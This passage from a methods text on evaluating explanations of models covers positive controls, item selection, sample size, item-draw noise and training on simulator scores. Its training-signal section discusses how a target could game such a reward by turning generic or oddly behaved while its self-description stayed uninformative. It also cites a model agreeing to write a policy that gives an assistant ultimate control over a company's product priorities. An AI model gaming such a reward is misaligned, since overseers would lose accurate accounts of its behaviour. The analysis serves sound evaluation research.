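If the bank's model approves applicants who look able to repay, describing it that way is accurate, but *q* is close to zero. Mills and colleagues chose to measure prediction because a fully faithful and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model accurately. But even a perfect explanation of a conventional model may not improve the reader's predictions.

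To check whether the test is at fault, the analyst can look for cases where the description and the simulator's own prediction differ, either by searching a larger pool of applications or by writing new ones. If a thorough search finds none, the description is redundant for this simulator, and the small gain is a fair result. If it finds many, the original test items were a poor choice.

Pres and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to describe when it refuses requests. The model complied with most of the training requests, which made them poor tests of what a rule implied about refusals. Vague and specific rules could earn similar scores, and training improved a simulator's predictions very little. The same method had worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused more often.

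### Positive controls

A positive control tests whether the simulator can use a description at all. The analyst builds a target with a known, unusual rule, writes a description that states the rule, and scores it with the same simulator and prompt used for the real description. For example, a program could copy the bank model's decisions but refuse every applicant whose surname begins with a letter from N to Z. Any competent simulator could apply this rule, but none would guess it without the description. If describing the rule doesn't raise the score, a small gain for the real description isn't evidence against that description.

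The simulator may be able to apply a rule and still not do so. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators often bypass explanations and solve the task themselves. Pres and colleagues first asked language-model judges how likely a response was under a stated rule, but found it hard to ensure that the judges applied the rule rather than their own views of what was good or safe. A positive control can reveal this problem, and rewording the prompt may fix it.

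The surname rule is a very easy control, because it is simple and affects about half of the applicants. A simulator could pass it and still fail to apply a subtle rule that matters for one applicant in twenty. It is better to run several controls, including one about as long, complicated and rarely relevant as the real description.

The test can also miss a real gain when a rule is rarely relevant. Suppose a rule matters for only five of the 200 applications, and the description corrects all five predictions without making any others wrong. The paired test described earlier gives a probability of 6%, which misses the 5% threshold even though the description is perfect and the simulator follows it exactly. Six corrections would give 3%, which meets the threshold.

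### The check in ALMANACS

Mills and colleagues checked GPT-4 with an invented target as a positive control. They gave every phrase that could fill one of a question's five blanks a numerical score based on its meaning. The target took a weighted sum of the five scores, using randomly chosen weights, and converted it into a probability of answering yes.

They wrote two true descriptions of this target. The vague one indicated how much each blank mattered, which phrases had the highest and lowest scores, and whether they made yes or no more likely. The detailed one gave the exact weights and the score of every phrase in the training questions. Neither covered the phrases that appeared only in the test questions. These are the divergences from the target's true probabilities, where lower is better:

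| Prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples only | 0.54 |
| The target's average answer, every time | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression on the training questions | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 with examples and the vague description | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with examples and the detailed description | 0.16 |

GPT-4 predicted better with a description, and better still with a more detailed one. This pattern is stronger evidence than a single success, because simply having more text in the prompt would be less likely to produce it.

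However, the control doesn't show that a modestly useful explanation would have measurably helped GPT-4 with a target it could already predict well. On the two real targets, where no explanation method reliably helped, GPT-4's average divergences were already 0.10 and 0.08 without explanations. The vague description's improvement was 0.24, more than twice the largest improvement possible on either one.

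The descriptions also differed in form. In the control, GPT-4 received a general account of how the target worked, whereas with the real targets it had to generalise from ten explanations of individual answers. A closer control would give GPT-4 true explanations of individual answers from an invented target that it could predict about as well as the real ones.

GPT-4 usually predicted better than people did, so Mills and colleagues think that ALMANACS, compared with a human study, is more likely to miss a real effect than to show a false one.

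### Choosing items on which the predictions differ

Items on which the description doesn't change the prediction contribute nothing to the gain. An analyst can concentrate on the others as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of inputs without running the target on them.
2. Record the simulator's predictions with and without the description.
3. Keep the inputs on which the two predictions differ.
4. Run the target on those inputs and count which prediction was right more often.

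For yes-or-no outputs, exactly one of the two predictions is right on each selected input, so the description gives no net gain if the predictions made with it are right 50% of the time. Selecting the inputs before running the target matters because an analyst who has seen the outputs could favour inputs that suit the description. If the simulator's answers vary between runs, running the prompt without the description twice and counting the predictions that change shows how many of the differences are random.

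Scores on the selected items are not estimates of overall fidelity. In the loan example, the real description changed the prediction on 32 of the 200 applications. It was right on 22 of those 32, or 69%, while the empty prompt was right on 31%. On all 200, the scores were 84% and 78%. The 69% therefore understates the description's overall fidelity, and the 38-point difference greatly overstates its overall gain, which is 6 points.

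If the pool represents ordinary applications, the overall gain is still easy to calculate. The predictions differed on 16% of the pool, and 16% of 38 points (37.5 before rounding) is 6 points. The overall fidelity can't be calculated from these figures, because it also depends on the items that the selection removed. If the analyst wrote the applications specially, even the overall gain is unknown until someone measures how often such cases occur among real applicants.

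Researchers also shouldn't build the test from the description alone. In one of their evaluations, Pres and colleagues gave a model's rule to Gemini, which wrote requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. Training the model's explanations raised the share of expected refusals that occurred from 36% to 92%. But one rule produced after training was that the model would not explain how to create a deadly pandemic, and Gemini's matching request asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus, which anyone would expect the model to refuse. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from requests that were easier to predict. Having a simulator predict the same responses without the rule would test this.

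### How many items does the test need?

A sample can include the right kinds of items and still be too small. Let *g* be the true gain and *c* the share of items on which the change of description switches the prediction between right and wrong. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the approximate number of items is

*n* = (1.96√*c* + 0.84√(*c* − *g*²))² / *g*²

Suppose the real description's 2-point advantage over the generic one is genuine, and the two texts lead to different results on 8% of applications. Then only the real description gives the right result on 5% of applications, and only the generic one does on 3%. Detecting this advantage reliably takes about 1,570 applications. With the analyst's 200, the chance of detecting it is only about 17%.

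| True gain | Items needed if 8% of results change | Items needed if 16% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 4 points | 390 | 780 |
| 6 points | 170 | 350 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. But the target doesn't have to run on every item. Only about 125 of the 1,570 applications would produce different predictions, so an analyst who selects those in advance needs the bank model's decisions only on them.

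A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the gain is zero. Suppose that, out of 200 applications, the simulator gets 10 right only with the real description and six right only with the generic one. The gain is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 6 points. To claim that the real description adds nothing useful, the analyst should decide beforehand what gain would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

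### Noise from the choice of items

These calculations assume that the items are independent and that both descriptions are tested on the same ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* shows how much scores can vary when the items change. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 10 passages at random from the 100 that most activated a feature, and produced a new description and new scores each time.

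For one feature of Pythia-160M, all five descriptions were about algebra and equations, and three were identical as printed. Those three had simulation scores of −0.008, 0.251 and 0.729, and the other two scored −0.177 and 0.498. The researchers attribute this spread to the passages used for scoring. Another feature's scores ranged from −0.316 to 0.707, but its descriptions varied more, from sections of academic papers to technical questions on forums, so differences between the descriptions may explain some of that range.

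Small samples alone could produce such swings. The printed simulation prompt asks for one number per text. If a score is computed from ten texts and the true correlation is 0.3, about 95% of scores would fall between −0.41 and 0.78. Detection scores varied much less, and the algebra feature scored 0.65 every time. But detection used at most ten activating passages and ten others. With all twenty, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, so smaller differences can't show up.

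Sampling error in individual features doesn't explain everything. The average simulation score over roughly 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and independent errors would almost cancel out in an average of that size. The five averages also ranked in the same order for Apertus-8B, a much larger model. The passages in each draw probably had something in common, such as similar positions in the features' ranked lists. Testing more features would not remove this kind of error, but repeating the draw would reveal it.

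The researchers recommend a *Stability Check* before comparing scores. This means repeating the evaluation with several independent draws and checking that at least half of the variation comes from lasting differences between features, and that the highest-scoring features overlap between draws at least twice as much as chance would predict.

An analyst testing whole-model descriptions can calculate the gain on several independent sets of items, but must score the real description and the baselines on the same items within each set. Otherwise, scoring one algebra description on two different draws of items could produce a "gain" of 0.74 for a text compared with itself.

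### Scores as a training signal

A weakness in the test matters more when developers train a model to score well on it. Pres and colleagues' method, Self-CTRL, trains a model's descriptions of itself, its behaviour, or both. For each request, the model writes a rule about how it handles such requests and, separately, a response. Eight copies of the model, each told to follow or reject a different ethical theory, judge whether the response complies with the rule. The main reward is their average verdict, without a baseline that leaves out the description. The researchers use that baseline only afterwards, when Gemini predicts whether the model will refuse each of 400 borderline requests.

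Subtracting the baseline during training would not have improved the descriptions. The method compares eight candidate descriptions for the same request and response, and rewards each relative to the group's average. The no-description score would be the same for all eight, so it would cancel out. The choice of requests matters more. If a simulator can predict a response without a description, a vague description and a precise one both get the full score, so training does not favour the precise one.

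When training changes behaviour, the baseline does matter, because each candidate response has its own. A reward for raw accuracy would favour any response that the simulator expected, including one it expected without reading the rule. The target could earn more by becoming conventional while its description stayed uninformative. Self-CTRL doesn't reward raw accuracy, but its results show the same danger. The accuracies with the rule below are calculated from the published baselines and normalised gains:

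| What training changed | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | About 71% | −9% |
| Descriptions | 73.2% | About 95% | 81% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | About 72% | −29% |

Behaviour training made the model slightly easier to predict with its rule, which would look like a small success if judged by raw accuracy. But the model became much easier to predict without the rule, so giving the simulator the rule now lowered its accuracy by more than before. Pres and colleagues explain that obeying a vague rule pushed the model towards generic, well-aligned behaviour, which a simulator already predicts without the rule.

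Rewarding the gain instead would have a different drawback, since a target could increase it by behaving oddly and describing that behaviour. Pres and colleagues mention a model that refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "bomb", a policy nobody would want even though its description would be very informative.

The 81% for trained descriptions also needs more baselines. In one example, the model agreed to write a policy giving an assistant ultimate control over a company's product priorities. The trained rule for requests about AI and human control listed credit card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm as things the model would refuse to explain. All eight judges found the response consistent with the rule. Trained rules for other categories listed similarly extreme harms, so their main message may have been that the model complies with almost everything else. Swapping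 the rules between categories, or always predicting compliance, would show how much of the gain came from that message.

### What each pattern of results permits

In the table below, "higher" and "lower" mean the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. "Similar" means the interval excludes any difference large enough to matter. If the interval is too wide to meet either condition, the analyst needs more items before using the table. A dash means the result doesn't affect the conclusion.

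| Real against prior-only | Real against shuffled | Real against generic | Positive control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | – | The description gave the simulator useful information particular to this target, unless it leaked labels or answers |
| Higher | Higher | Similar | – | The description helps, but a general text about such models would help as much |
| Higher | Similar | Higher | – | The descriptions contain something useful that the generic text lacks, but it applies to the other targets too |
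| Higher | Similar | Similar | – | Any description of this kind helps about equally |
| Similar | Higher | – | Passed | Descriptions of other targets mislead the simulator, and the real one adds nothing useful to its own predictions on these items |
| Similar | Similar | Similar | Passed | The description is redundant, too vague or irrelevant to these items, but not necessarily false |
| Similar | Similar | Similar | Failed | The test permits no conclusion about the description |
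| Lower | – | – | Passed | The description misleads this simulator, because it is false or because the simulator applies it too widely |
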